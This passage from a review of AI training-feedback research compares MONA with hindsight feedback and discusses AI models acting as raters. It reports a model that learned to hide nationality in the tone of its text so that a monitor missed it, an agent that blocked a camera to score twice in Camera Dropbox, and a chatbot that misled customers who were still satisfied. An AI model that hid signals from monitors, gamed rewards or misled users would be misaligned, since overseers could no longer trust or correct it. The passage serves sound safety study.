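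With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone. For a Welsh teacher whose expenses nearly equalled her income, it described her debts as very low. For an English teacher with the same figures, it warned that she had hardly any money to spare. The monitor did not detect this, but the model's decisions changed when the researchers changed only the nationality. With MONA, the decisions stayed the same, because the rewriting step received no reward for a successful decision later. The model made about as many right decisions as is possible without knowing the nationality.

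When Farquhar and colleagues instead based the approval on what an unchanging copy of the model decided after reading the text, the hidden signals came back. They therefore object to the kind of hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues recommend. But the two proposals deal with different dangers. Hindsight feedback exposes a single answer that misleads the rater. MONA can't prevent such answers, because a model trained with it can still gain by making a bad step look good. MONA removes the reward for a plan spread over several steps, and approval based on outcomes can restore that reward. Farquhar and colleagues would deal with misleading single answers in other ways, such as helping the overseer check them.

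We don't yet know whether people can give the approval MONA needs. In the experiments, the approval came from language models or a formula. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested something a little closer to an imperfect human overseer. In the grid game Camera Dropbox, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. With a perfect overseer, the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the overseer with programs that had learned to recognise good and bad behaviour from examples. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had practised for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure may be due more to the training than to the overseer.

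The human experiments suggest that people can probably approve steps well if they can check the relevant facts themselves. Participants took account of where a delivery van was heading when they knew the map and the value of every object on it, but they failed to foresee a bad purchase when the chatbot was their only source of facts. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For harder cases, they suggest the overseer could commission a research team or use a prediction market. They don't recommend MONA for today's models, for which they consider monitoring sufficient.

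### When the rater is another AI

No reliable figure seems to exist for how much training feedback now comes from AI raters. Even in research on human feedback, though, programs often stand in for people:

| Study | Who judged during training | Who tested the result |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | A language model playing the customer | A simulated customer, then 200 people |
| Zhao and colleagues | A language model playing the customer, and an automatic check | Automatic tests |
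| Farquhar and colleagues | Language models, automatic checks and a formula | Automatic tests |
| Liu and colleagues | Real users, with a language model interpreting their replies | A language model |
| Han and colleagues | Real users and paid annotators | Real users |

Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI feedback trained models about as well, on average, as human feedback. The two kinds of rater may still make different mistakes. In the shopping study, though, both the simulated customer and the real ones were satisfied with a chatbot that misled them, which suggests that they share this weakness.

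Other human habits may not carry over to language models used as raters. A model that rates each answer separately can't adjust its ratings to a learner's usual standard, because it doesn't have the earlier answers. It also doesn't get tired, or stop responding once the learner seems good enough. These are inferences from how such raters work, and a designer could easily remove the first difference by including earlier answers in the rater's instructions.

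The instructions can also determine how an unclear reaction is interpreted. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) had a language model classify the user's next message as positive or negative feedback. The instructions told the model to count moving on to the next stage as positive, but to lean towards negative if a message sounded neutral. The researchers made this choice in advance for all users, whereas Loftin and colleagues' algorithm inferred what each trainer's silence meant from the rest of that trainer's feedback.
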